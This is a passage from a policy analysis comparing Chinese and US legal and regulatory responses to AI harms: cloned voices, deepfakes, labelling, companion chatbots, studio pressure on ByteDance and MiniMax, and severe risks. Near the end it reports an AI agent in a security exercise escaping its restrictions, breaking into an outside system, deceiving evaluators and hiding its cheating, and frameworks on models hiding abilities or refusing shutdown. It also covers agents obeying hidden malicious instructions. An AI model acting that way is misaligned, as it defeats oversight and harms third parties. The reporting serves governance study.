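The claimant in the "Meng Shuai" case lost partly because he could not show which recordings the company had used. Beijing News describes this kind of proof as the biggest difficulty in AI disputes, because developers control the algorithms and platforms control the operating data. Under the Opinions, if a party refuses without good reason to hand over documents or data it holds, the court may accept the other side's claim that the material would hurt the refusing party's case. This would help a voice actor suing a company that refused to produce its training records, but it would help less if the company had never kept any. Even so, the Shanghai court has already held a company liable after it failed to explain where a voice came from.

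The Opinions are more specific about copyright. Claimants must first show that the AI system generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to their own work. If the developer denies infringement, it must produce evidence about its training data, training process and how the model works. The developer cannot escape liability by pointing out that AI made the content. Judges also consider who supplied the data, what each party did, what precautions it took and how much it earned.

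The court left open whether AI-generated content can be copyrighted and whether developers infringe copyright by training models on other people's works without permission. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said opinions had differed widely during drafting.

Lower courts still have to decide such cases, and the Supreme People's Court plans to guide them through selected cases and answers to judges' questions until it is ready to set a rule. The Beijing Internet Court has already protected a picture that a user made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because the user's choice of prompts and settings reflected personal judgment. For now, a company that trains on audiobooks without permission cannot be sure whether it owes the publishers anything, even if nobody can recognise a voice in its product.

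### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

Courts also protect developers. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. He corrected it, but its replies still treated the information as true, and one promised him 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. It also suggested taking the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he sued the company behind the chatbot there for 9,999 yuan.

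The court dismissed Liang's claim, according to *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (宋 and 王, 2026). It ruled that the chatbot's promise was not binding because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make commitments. It also found no evidence that the company had used the chatbot to make an offer on its behalf. The judges added that Liang could not reasonably rely on such a promise because generated text is so unpredictable. A shop that sets up a chatbot to offer its customers refunds would be in a weaker position, because the shop itself would have decided to make the offer.

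Liang had to prove fault because the court classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, which would have been subject to strict liability. The judges reasoned that a chatbot's answers have no stable quality that an inspector could check against a standard. They also thought strict liability would burden developers too heavily and hold back innovation.

The court then asked whether the company had taken enough care, and looked at three duties:

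- **Harmful content:** Providers must check strictly for illegal or harmful content. For ordinary errors they must take effective measures to improve accuracy, but they do not have to guarantee it.
- **Warnings:** They must tell users prominently that answers come from AI and may be wrong. Questions that affect someone's personal safety or property need a clearer warning.
- **Technical measures:** They must use the methods that are standard in the industry. Services for healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship have to meet a higher standard.

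The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and next to the chat. It had also completed the security assessment and filing that regulators require, and had several layers of safeguards. The judges found that it was not at fault. Neither side appealed.

Companies therefore have two reasons to complete the filing, because it lets them launch and can also help them in court. However, a completed filing is weak evidence that a particular answer was reliable.

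Liang's case was easy for the company to defend because he had suffered no actual harm. A student who missed a deadline because of a false answer could show a loss, but would still have to prove that the developer had been careless. 宋 and 王 point out that the ruling leaves open what developers owe to children or mentally vulnerable users who suffer serious harm. People's Court Daily mentions another case in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge. A false accusation damages someone's reputation, so the harm is much easier to see.

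### Leaving room for innovation

In March 2026 the president of the Supreme People's Court, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that courts had accurately judged the "margin for error" in technological innovation. According to Dang (2026), in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*, his report cited an unnamed case, closely resembling Liang's, in which the developer had taken due care and caused no actual harm.

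The Opinions likewise tell judges to encourage exploration and tolerate failure. They also allow courts to clear developers who publish open-source code for free and openly explain its functions and security risks, People's Court Daily reports.

The adjudication committee took a stricter view when it discussed the draft. It wanted judges to restrain developers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. The two positions are compatible if courts forgive honest mistakes and punish deliberate copying, which is roughly what they have done so far. The policy should therefore matter more in disputes about false answers and training data than in cases like Yin's, where a company chose to clone an identifiable person.

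### What a hundred cloned voices might cost

Even a clear rule may not deter a company if breaking it costs little. Suppose a firm clones 100 voices without permission, 5% of the owners sue, 80% of those who sue win, and each winner receives 250,000 yuan. The award is taken from Yin's case, and the other figures are assumptions.

Suppose a firm clones 100 voices without permission, five of the owners sue, and four win. The firm would pay 1 million yuan in damages, or 10,000 yuan for each voice it cloned. If a licence costs 50,000 yuan per voice, licensing all 100 would have cost 5 million yuan, so the firm would save 4 million yuan by breaking the law.

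The expected cost per voice is the share of owners who sue, multiplied by their chance of winning and the average award. For the cost to equal the price of a licence, 25% of the owners would have to sue, because 0.25 × 0.8 × 250,000 is 50,000. The average award matters just as much. The table also shows the result if everyone received 50,000 yuan, as Wang Lin did in Shanghai:

| Share of owners who sue | Cost per voice if awards are 50,000 yuan | Cost per voice if awards are 250,000 yuan |
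|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan |
| 25% | 10,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan |
| 100% | 40,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan |

If awards are the size of Wang's, damages alone would not justify buying a 50,000-yuan licence, even if every owner sued. But licences for less famous voices may cost much less, and courts consider market prices when they set damages.

The calculation leaves out several costs, including the firm's own legal fees, which it has to pay whether or not it wins. If those fees are 50,000 yuan a case, the expected cost rises from 10,000 to 12,500 yuan per voice, and the two options cost the same when 20% of the owners sue. Paying damages also doesn't give the firm the right to keep using a voice, so a firm that loses may still have to withdraw it or pay for a licence.

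An injunction could force the firm to withdraw a voice much earlier. If the firm has 100 voices, the loss may be small unless most of its customers come for one famous voice. Publicity could cost more, because news of one successful claim may prompt other owners to check whether the firm has copied their voices too. The firm could then face far more lawsuits than it expected.

Even a small risk of action by regulators could cost the firm more than all the damages. If the five lawsuits together created a 10% chance that regulators would suspend the app, and suspension would cost the firm 50 million yuan, the expected loss would be 5 million yuan, as much as licensing every voice. The 10% and 50 million yuan figures are invented for illustration.

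### Why few people may sue

The rate at which owners sue is the hardest figure to estimate. Owners first have to discover the copy, then pay for a lawyer and perhaps a forensic test, with no certainty of winning. People's Court Daily reports that victims also struggle to gather evidence and find somewhere to complain. Someone who expects an award like Wang's may reasonably give up.

Suing together would spread the cost. Chinese courts let people with similar claims sue through representatives, but only securities cases have a procedure that automatically includes every victim who does not opt out. So the owners of the 100 voices would have to find one another and agree to sue. Their cases would also differ, since one owner might have signed a broad contract and another might have a voice that few people recognise.

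Deceived customers could in theory win larger sums. The Opinions support punitive damages for consumers when a seller commits fraud by using AI to fake a celebrity's endorsement. China's consumer law sets these damages at three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. If a fake endorsement sold a 100-yuan cream to 1,000 people, the seller could owe them 500,000 yuan in damages, twice Yin's award, plus refunds. But few people will go to court over 500 yuan, and the celebrity would get none of the money.

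### How a judgment reaches companies that nobody has sued

Many companies, unlike the firm in this calculation, do not decide whether to follow the law on profit alone. At a large company, lawyers usually have to review whether a new voice product is legal before it can launch. Before Yin's case, they could argue that a licence for the recordings was enough. The court rejected that argument, so approving a product without the speaker's consent is now much harder to justify.

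Zhao argues that the Opinions matter to companies well before any dispute reaches court. How a company manages training data, keeps records and handles complaints may later decide whether a judge finds it at fault. A sensible company would therefore get written consent, record where each voice came from and assign someone to answer notices, all of which affects even people who never sue.

Lawsuits probably put the least pressure on small sellers. Si Yanli, the deputy head of the court's research office, said anyone can fake a voice convincingly for a few yuan. Someone who sells voice clones at that price is unlikely to have a legal department or enough money to pay a large award. Victims may do better to notify the platform or AI provider that the seller uses, because it has more to lose.

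Judgments can also affect companies through regulators. A lawsuit over one voice, for example, could lead a regulator to inspect the whole app. In September 2025 a vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court proposed that courts promptly tell cyberspace, police, market and intellectual property authorities about problems they find in AI cases (Cao, 2025, *Judges call for joint oversight of AI expansion*). The Opinions now call for similar coordination.

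If the judgment in Yin's case changed how companies behave, recording contracts signed after April 2024 should more often contain a separate request for permission to make an AI version of the speaker's voice. Researchers could test this by comparing them with older contracts from the same studios and checking archived versions of voice apps' terms for new rules on consent.

Hongguo's new demands on producers are weak evidence of what Zhao Liying's lawsuit achieved, because other actors and the broadcasting regulator were also putting pressure on the company. A large rise in separate consent clauses soon after Yin's judgment, when no new regulation required them, would be stronger evidence that a lawsuit had an effect.

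### Lawsuits by prosecutors

Prosecutors can sue without waiting for individual victims to do so. The Personal Information Protection Law lets them and certain consumer and other organisations bring a public-interest suit when a company unlawfully handles personal information and infringes many people's rights. Liao's case suggests that AI companies could face these suits. If replacing one blogger's face without consent violates the blogger's personal information rights, an app that does the same to thousands of people is an obvious target for such a suit.

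In such a suit, the victims would not have to find one another or pay for a forensic test, and the prosecutor could ask the court to stop the practice throughout the app. For the firm with 100 cloned voices, an order to delete them all could do more harm than four separate damages awards.

Prosecutors who bring public-interest suits are part of the state and choose which cases to pursue. They are more likely to pursue an abuse that the leadership has already condemned than one by a company that local officials want to protect. Their suits therefore reflect official priorities as well as legal pressure from citizens.

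Dang reports that prosecutors charged 4,739 people in 2025 over data security breaches in fields such as AI and e-commerce. That total is weak evidence about cloned voices, because it spans several industries and covers only criminal charges, whereas most disputes over consent are civil.

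## Chinese and US rules on the same everyday harms

American law forbids many of the same AI abuses as Chinese law, but it leaves much more of the enforcement to victims and rarely requires approval before a product launches. Many of the rules come from the states, so an actor's rights over a cloned voice can depend on where she lives or sues.

| Harm | Country | Main rule | Who enforces it | Remedy | Example |
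|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices and faces | China | Civil Code; consent duty in the deep synthesis rule | Courts, CAC | Order to stop, apology, damages | Shanghai appeal court upheld 50,000 yuan for a voice actor, September 2026 |
| | US | State laws, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Mostly the people copied | Injunction, damages | Musicians expanded a class action against Suno, November 2026 |
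| Sexual deepfakes | China | Bans on obscene content; Civil Code | Police, CAC, courts | Removal, penalties, damages | Beijing court awarded damages over an AI-altered profile picture, published September 2025 |
| | US | TAKE IT DOWN Act and state laws | Prosecutors, Federal Trade Commission, states | Prison or fines; removal within 48 hours | California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over its chatbot Grok, January 2026 |
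| Unlabelled AI content | China | Labelling measures of 2025 | CAC and local offices | Corrections, warnings, penalties | Warnings to three ByteDance products, April 2026 |
| | US | State laws, such as California's AI Transparency Act | State and local government lawyers | $5,000 per violation per day in California | Judge struck down a separate law on election deepfakes, August 2025 |
| Companion chatbots | China | Companion rules of 2026 | CAC and other agencies | Fines up to 200,000 yuan, suspension | Shanghai office summoned Zhumengdao's operator in June 2025, before the rules |
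| | US | State laws, including California's and New York's | Injured users in California, attorney general in New York | At least $1,000 per violation in California | Character.AI and Google agreed to settle families' lawsuits, January 2026 |

### Voices, faces and class actions

*Lehrman v. Lovo*, a New York case, closely resembles Yin's. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings to anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. According to their complaint, the clients said the recordings were for research and test scripts. The actors later found AI versions of their voices in a text-to-speech product sold by Lovo, a California company.

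In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed their claim that the cloned voices infringed copyright, because US copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it. He allowed their claims under New York's laws on deceptive business practices and commercial use of a person's voice to continue. The ruling decided only which claims could proceed. Like the Beijing judges, he separated rights in a recording from rights in a voice, though he had to rely on a state statute to protect the voice.

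Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is closer to China's identifiability test. It protects a voice that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the sound is real or simulated. It also allows lawsuits against companies that offer tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies of people. China's Civil Code has no equivalent clause on tools, so the judges in He's case had to examine what the app's developer had done. The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody.

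In late 2026, American claimants were still relying on a combination of state laws. On 24 November, 16 more plaintiffs, including the band The Chicks, joined the singer Jason Isbell's class action against the AI music company Suno, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*, a news aggregator. Their complaint relies on the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their identity, and on an Illinois law protecting biometric data such as voiceprints. Like Liao's claim in Beijing, the biometric claim concerns what a company did with someone's features as well as what the audience can recognise.

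The class action may matter more than the difference in legal theory. In the earlier example of a firm that cloned 100 voices, breaking the law was cheaper than buying licences because only five owners sued. In an American court, a certified damages class could include every owner who didn't opt out. If all 100 received 50,000 yuan each, as Wang Lin did, the firm would owe 5 million yuan, the full price of the licences. However, a judge may refuse to certify the class if the owners' contracts and voices differ too much to be handled together.

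### Sexual deepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims have to find an image before they can request its removal, but they don't need a court order. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

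China bans pornography, so a platform has to remove an explicit fake whether or not the person shown consented. The ban also covers sexual chats that harm nobody outside the conversation. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of the companion app Alien Chat to prison for producing obscene material for profit, although users had chosen to take part in the chats. The developers appealed. The American law would not apply to such chats because they contain no intimate images of a real person.

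The two systems are closer when an image is humiliating but not explicit. Cheng, the photography group member whose profile picture was turned into a scantily clad anime figure, won her case because she could be identified and had not consented. An American in her position might have to rely on state law, because the federal law covers nudity and sexual conduct and requires fakes to look authentic.

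Public anger can also change American products before a court rules. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were producing sexualised pictures of real women and children. xAI restricted the editing of real people's pictures after an international outcry, while regulators in several countries were investigating. As in several of the Chinese cases, public and official pressure came too close together to separate their effects.

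### Labels

The countries differ most on labels for AI-made content. China requires visible or audible labels nationwide, while the US has no comparable national duty. California's AI Transparency Act, which takes effect on 2 August 2026, covers only providers with more than a million monthly users and does not cover text. These providers must put a hidden marker in AI-made images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible label, and provide a free detection tool.

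Viewers in China should therefore see a label by default, while those in California may have to use the detection tool. Under both systems, people who want to deceive others can crop out a label, strip the metadata or use software that adds neither.

### Companions and product liability

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to AI and should take a break. China's companion rules require a similar reminder every two hours, for adults as well as minors.

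The California law lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. At that minimum, thirty violations would cost a company about as much as the largest fine under China's companion rules. Chinese companies, however, have more to fear from suspension than from fines.

American families began suing before California had such a law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, the Florida case that Chinese policy experts later cited. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design and declining to hold at that stage that the chatbot's replies were protected speech. In Liang's case, the Hangzhou court instead classed a chatbot as a service, so he had to prove fault. American product law can also require proof of careless design, so the practical difference may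 be smaller than it appears. A Chinese court might treat a child's death quite differently from Liang's complaint.

Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. By then it faced several lawsuits, a federal inquiry and new state laws, so Garcia's case was probably only one of the causes. The January 2026 settlements avoided a trial, so higher courts had no chance to rule on whether such a chatbot is a product.

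In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. The timing suggests the suit at least hurried the company, although OpenAI may already have been working on the controls.

### Hollywood's letters over Seedance 2.0

American companies have also put pressure on Chinese AI products directly. On 11 February 2026, the Irish director Ruairi Robinson posted a Seedance 2.0 clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and said it had taken a two-line prompt. ByteDance had already stopped Jimeng users from uploading real people's faces, but that ban would not have stopped Robinson if he used only text, because the model had presumably learned during training what the actors look like. TechSpot reported that week that ByteDance had launched the model in China and planned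 a global release through its video editor CapCut.

Disney and Paramount sent cease-and-desist letters within days. Disney accused ByteDance of "hijacking" its characters, and Paramount also objected to ByteDance training its models on Paramount's films without consent. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained about the use of its members' voices and faces. According to TheWrap's *ByteDance to Implement AI Safeguards After Seedance 2.0 Pushback From Disney, Paramount*, ByteDance promised on 16 February to "strengthen current safeguards" against unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses, but it did not explain how.

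The promise did not satisfy the studios. Warner Bros., Netflix and Sony also sent letters, and on 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, sent its own. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes it as the association's first such letter to a major AI firm. The MPA was still finding copies of its members' characters online and gave ByteDance until 27 February to set out in writing what it had done. Warner Bros. said AI companies follow a familiar pattern of attracting attention with copyrighted material, then adding safeguards once lawyers write to them. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has done the same more than once.

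ByteDance then reportedly paused the global launch. No Film School's *Seedance 2.0 Suspended* credits the report to the technology publication The Information and adds that ByteDance had not confirmed it. The legal threats are an obvious explanation, but the article also suggests that the cause could be a technical fault or the high cost of generating so much video.

In a letter on 17 March, US senators Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the NO FAKES bill, and Peter Welch demanded that ByteDance shut the model down and remove unlicensed material from its data. They called the company's promises a "delay tactic" and made compliance a condition of "sustainable economic ties" with free-market countries, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but ByteDance had reason to take a threat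 to its market access seriously, because Congress had passed a law in 2024 to make it sell TikTok's US business or face a ban.

### A more restricted release

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 through CapCut in late March, after having an outside firm test its safeguards. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that CapCut blocked images and videos containing real faces and the unauthorised generation of copyrighted characters. Every video carried a visible watermark and a hidden record of its origin. The model went first to paying users in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, but not to users in the US or India.

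American users got access soon afterwards. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, lists the US among the later markets. It also warns that CapCut's safeguards may not cover videos made through other companies' services, which can connect to the model directly. If they don't, users could make clips elsewhere that CapCut would block.

In August, ByteDance and the MPA signed an agreement on safeguards for Seedance and the image generator Seedream. It covers models offered through TikTok, TikTok's US joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina (MLex, *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property*, 2026). The two sides had not shared specific details, according to Knapp's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (2026). In statements quoted in PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood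 Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026), both promised further work on safeguards, but neither mentioned licence fees or retraining the models. Paramount's objection to training may therefore remain unresolved.

There is some evidence that the safeguards work. ByteDance launched the next version, Seedance 2.5, on 31 July. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a summary of a Deadline report, describes research in which this version blocked attempts to copy Hollywood material. In October VN.ai, a start-up that checks AI models for copyright problems and has a commercial interest in finding them, published tests of 15 models. Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian report on the tests, says that ByteDance's results had improved markedly since the studios' letters. But all 15 models, including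 Seedance 2.5, produced protected characters at least once even when the prompt did not name them.

The studios probably deserve more credit for the block on characters than for the block on faces. ByteDance had already restricted real faces in China before the Cruise clip appeared, so it might have done the same abroad anyway. But it added protection for the studios' characters after their letters, and the studios had specifically demanded it. Computing costs could explain a delayed launch, but not the decision to block characters such as Darth Vader.

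### The lawsuit against MiniMax

On 16 September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. did sue another Chinese developer, MiniMax, in California for copyright infringement. MiniMax is the Shanghai company that makes the video generator Hailuo. It also runs Talkie, a companion app that competes with Character.AI in the US, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025).

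MiniMax marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", according to *Disney, Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The company used AI-made pictures of the studios' characters in advertisements and paid Instagram users to promote the product with them. It kept offering the service after the studios sent a letter demanding that it stop.

In December the judge threatened to dismiss the studios' suit because more than 90 days had passed since they filed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. Specialists told the studios that formally delivering the legal papers in Singapore and China could take 8 to 24 months. A film studio can wait that long and pay for specialists in two countries, but an individual voice actor usually cannot.

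In May 2026 the judge, Stanley Blumenfeld, refused to dismiss the case. MiniMax's Shanghai affiliate had argued that a US court had no power over it, but he found enough of a connection to the US, partly because of an application to register the MiniMax name as a US trademark. He also found that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement both in training and in Hailuo's output. Their lawyers' sample videos suggested that the tool readily copied characters, and the advertisements supported a claim that MiniMax had encouraged users to infringe. The studios still have to prove these allegations.

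The potential damages are much larger than in the Chinese cases. US law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. For 50 works the maximum would be $7.5 million, while miHoYo received about $112,000 for 63 game characters' voices. Collecting damages in China could be difficult, but MiniMax would have to consider how an unpaid judgment could affect its US business.

The suit is not known to have made MiniMax change Hailuo. In VN.ai's tests, another MiniMax model, H3, broke brand-safety standards in 55% of attempts to make a video from a picture, for example by putting a well-known character in a violent scene. That figure doesn't measure copyright infringement, and the studios may object to H3 less than to Hailuo. ByteDance changed its product within about six weeks of the first letters, without being sued, whereas MiniMax was still contesting its case after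 eight months. ByteDance had a bigger international business to protect, and its model was easier to change because it had not yet released it abroad.

The studios have made similar claims against American developers. In August 2026 they were opposing US image generator Midjourney's attempt to narrow their lawsuit against it, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. This makes it less likely that they targeted ByteDance and MiniMax simply for being Chinese.

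### Four routes to similar rules

Two countries can come to require or practise the same safeguards, known as norm convergence, without either influencing the other. Yin and the Lovo plaintiffs had recorded their voices for one purpose and found them on sale for another. They sued over much the same harm, and there is no sign that either court followed the other. The same explanation fits the reactions to Pan's cloned voice and to Grok's sexualised pictures. Similar harms are probably the main reason the two countries' rules on voices, faces and sexual deepfakes look alike.

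Access to foreign markets and the threat of lawsuits both influenced Seedance. The two are hard to separate, because a company with no American business would have little to fear from Hollywood's lawyers. In the MiniMax ruling, a step the company had taken to protect its name in the US helped bring it before an American court. These pressures can change a company's product without changing Chinese law. They also favour people with money. Hollywood got a formal agreement on its characters, while Chinese voice actors were still complaining about clones in November.

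China has also borrowed legal ideas from the US. The "safe harbour" and "red flag" rules that Chinese judges now adapt to AI come from a 1998 American copyright law. The evidence of borrowing is weaker for companion chatbots. The CAC published its draft rules two months after California adopted its law, but China's existing limits on children's gaming could have led to similar rules. A drafting note that mentioned California, or unusual wording shared by the two texts, would be better evidence.

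Chinese rules may also affect products sold abroad. The Next Web links the watermarks on CapCut's videos to European transparency rules. But ByteDance already had to label AI videos in China, and it may have found it cheaper to use similar technology everywhere.

### Agreement on paper and in practice

Similar rules can protect users quite differently in the two countries. Both now expect AI companies to respond when someone reports an illegal fake, but a Chinese company may also be inspected during an enforcement campaign, while an American one may face a class action. Different laws can also give users much the same protection. Character.AI restricted minors' chats under pressure from lawsuits and officials, whereas Chinese companies must restrict them under a national rule.

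Researchers could compare enforcement fairly simply by uploading the same unlabelled AI videos to Douyin and TikTok and counting how many each platform labels within a week. Douyin should label more if China's requirement that platforms check metadata works. Similar results would mean either that the Chinese rule has little effect or that TikTok does voluntarily what Douyin must do by law. Repeating the test with the metadata removed would show how much each platform can detect without it.

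There is also a good case against calling these rules convergent. The CAC enforces AI labels together with bans on political content, and a system that records where a video came from can help police find critics as well as fraudsters. The companion rules also mix protection with political control. American lawmakers have far less freedom to restrict speech, and protection varies so much between states that there may be no single American norm for China to converge with.

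This objection is strongest for political speech. In 2024 the YouTuber Christopher Kohls made a parody ad using a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then a presidential candidate. California passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes that also required labels on parody, in text so large that it would have filled his whole screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025 for violating free speech. A Chinese platform would almost certainly delete a similar video of a Chinese leader, even if it were labeled.

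## Whether these pressures reach severe AI risks

Yin, Zhao Liying and the families who sued Character.AI all objected to something that had already happened. Severe risks are large-scale harms from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Public anger and lawsuits may do little to prevent these harms, because they have no victims until they occur.

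### Why anger and lawsuits may come too late

An outcry usually needs a victim people can sympathise with and a company they can blame. Pan needed only one video to show what Seedance could do with his face, but a chatbot that could guide someone through making a pathogen looks like any other chatbot to almost all its users. Many will like it because the same knowledge helps it answer biology homework questions. Existential worries did attract attention in Bei Zhang's sample of Weibo posts, but a post about human extinction doesn't identify a specific fault that a company could fix.

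Courts are even less suited to preventing disasters. Damages normally require harm that has already happened, and only someone whose own personality rights are under threat can seek an early injunction under Article 997. Nobody therefore has grounds to seek either over a pandemic that may never happen.

The threat of damages is also too weak a deterrent if the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth 50 billion yuan releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 1 trillion yuan of damage. The expected harm is 1 billion yuan, but the developer cannot lose more than 50 billion, so its own expected loss is only 50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for 100 million yuan would be worth the cost to society, but the developer would save money by leaving it out.

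### What one serious incident could change

The counterargument is that a single serious incident could bring binding rules very quickly. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people, and Weibo users accused officials of hiding the cause. Within 18 days the central government had suspended approval of new railway projects and ordered trains to run more slowly. Ministry officials also called in carmakers 18 days after the Xiaomi crash.

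AI regulators would already have a way to act, because companies must complete a filing before they launch a public service. The CAC could hold up new filings, have app stores remove a model and demand extra tests without waiting for a new law. No American agency has such a general power over chatbots.

The tests would have to change to screen for severe risks, though. Under the technical standard issued for filing in 2024, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, mostly concerning banned content, discrimination and people's rights. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. That may be a reasonable target for offensive remarks, but a model that gave usable weapons advice one time in ten would be extremely dangerous. The standard also mentions models that deceive people or help make biological weapons, but only includes a request that companies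 pay attention to those risks.

Filing can also miss a model that a developer uses only in-house, or one that people abroad download and run themselves.

Rules made quickly can also be flawed. The rules that followed the ZAO affair did not address users' main complaint. After the Wenzhou crash, the authorities also told newspapers to limit their coverage. Similar secrecy after an AI accident would make it harder for other developers to avoid the same mistake.

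### A warning from July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent in a cybersecurity exercise at OpenAI got round its restrictions and broke into another company's system. It also deceived its evaluators and tried to hide its cheating, according to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a Chinese report on a September brief from the UN's independent scientific panel on AI.

Chinese officials seem to have noticed the OpenAI incident within two months. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, describes models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee cites industry reports and does not name a company, but the description closely matches the incident. A harm abroad can influence Chinese policy before anything comparable has become public in China, as with the Florida teenager's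 death and the companion rules.

### What Chinese officials ask of developers

Under the CAC's guidance, the committee published the first version of its framework in 2024, the second in September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Framework 2.0, which added dependence on human-like AI as a risk, also went much further than the first version on catastrophic risks and the misuse of open-source models. A commentator quoted by China Daily said Framework 2.0 brought China closer to international norms such as trustworthy AI.

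Framework 3.0 goes further. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop beyond people's ability to predict or control it. One of the five main principles now includes preventing loss of control. The committee also lists the risks of models seizing system permissions, hiding their abilities or refusing to shut down, and devotes a nine-page appendix to AI agents.

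The framework isn't binding, so an inspector can't fine a company merely for ignoring it. But Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. Companies therefore have some reason to follow it, particularly if they need the CAC's cooperation on filings.

Under the plan, companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, conceded that testing still has gaps. He said China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. His admission is more informative than the plan because officials have little reason to exaggerate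 their own shortcomings.

Ordinary citizens seem to have had little influence on any of these documents. The committee drafted Framework 3.0 with research institutes and companies, and there is no sign that it was responding to public complaints.

### What Chinese developers publish and test

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and other countries. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies. So far it has mainly represented China in international discussions, and it has no known power to delay the release of an AI system.

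Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. Signing took little effort, so what the companies have published since is better evidence of their safety work.

The most detailed Chinese work on severe risks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and a separate report testing Chinese and foreign models against it. The framework has yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which a model should not cross. No model crossed a red line, or even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Models have improved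 so much since then that these results are a poor guide to the risks of models released in 2026.

DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model for anyone to download. The tests were useful to researchers but came too late to inform the decision to release it.

Outside evaluators have been more critical. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, reported that one version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. DeepSeek's agents were also 12 times more likely than the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The testers work for a government that competes with China, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from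 bias alone. The figures are more than a year old.

The gap looks smaller in company policies. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on safety. DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D and Alibaba a D-minus, while Anthropic and OpenAI received a C-plus. But two American companies, Meta and xAI, also received a D, so poor safety practice is not unique to China.

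### The White House accord

American rules on severe risks are also mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

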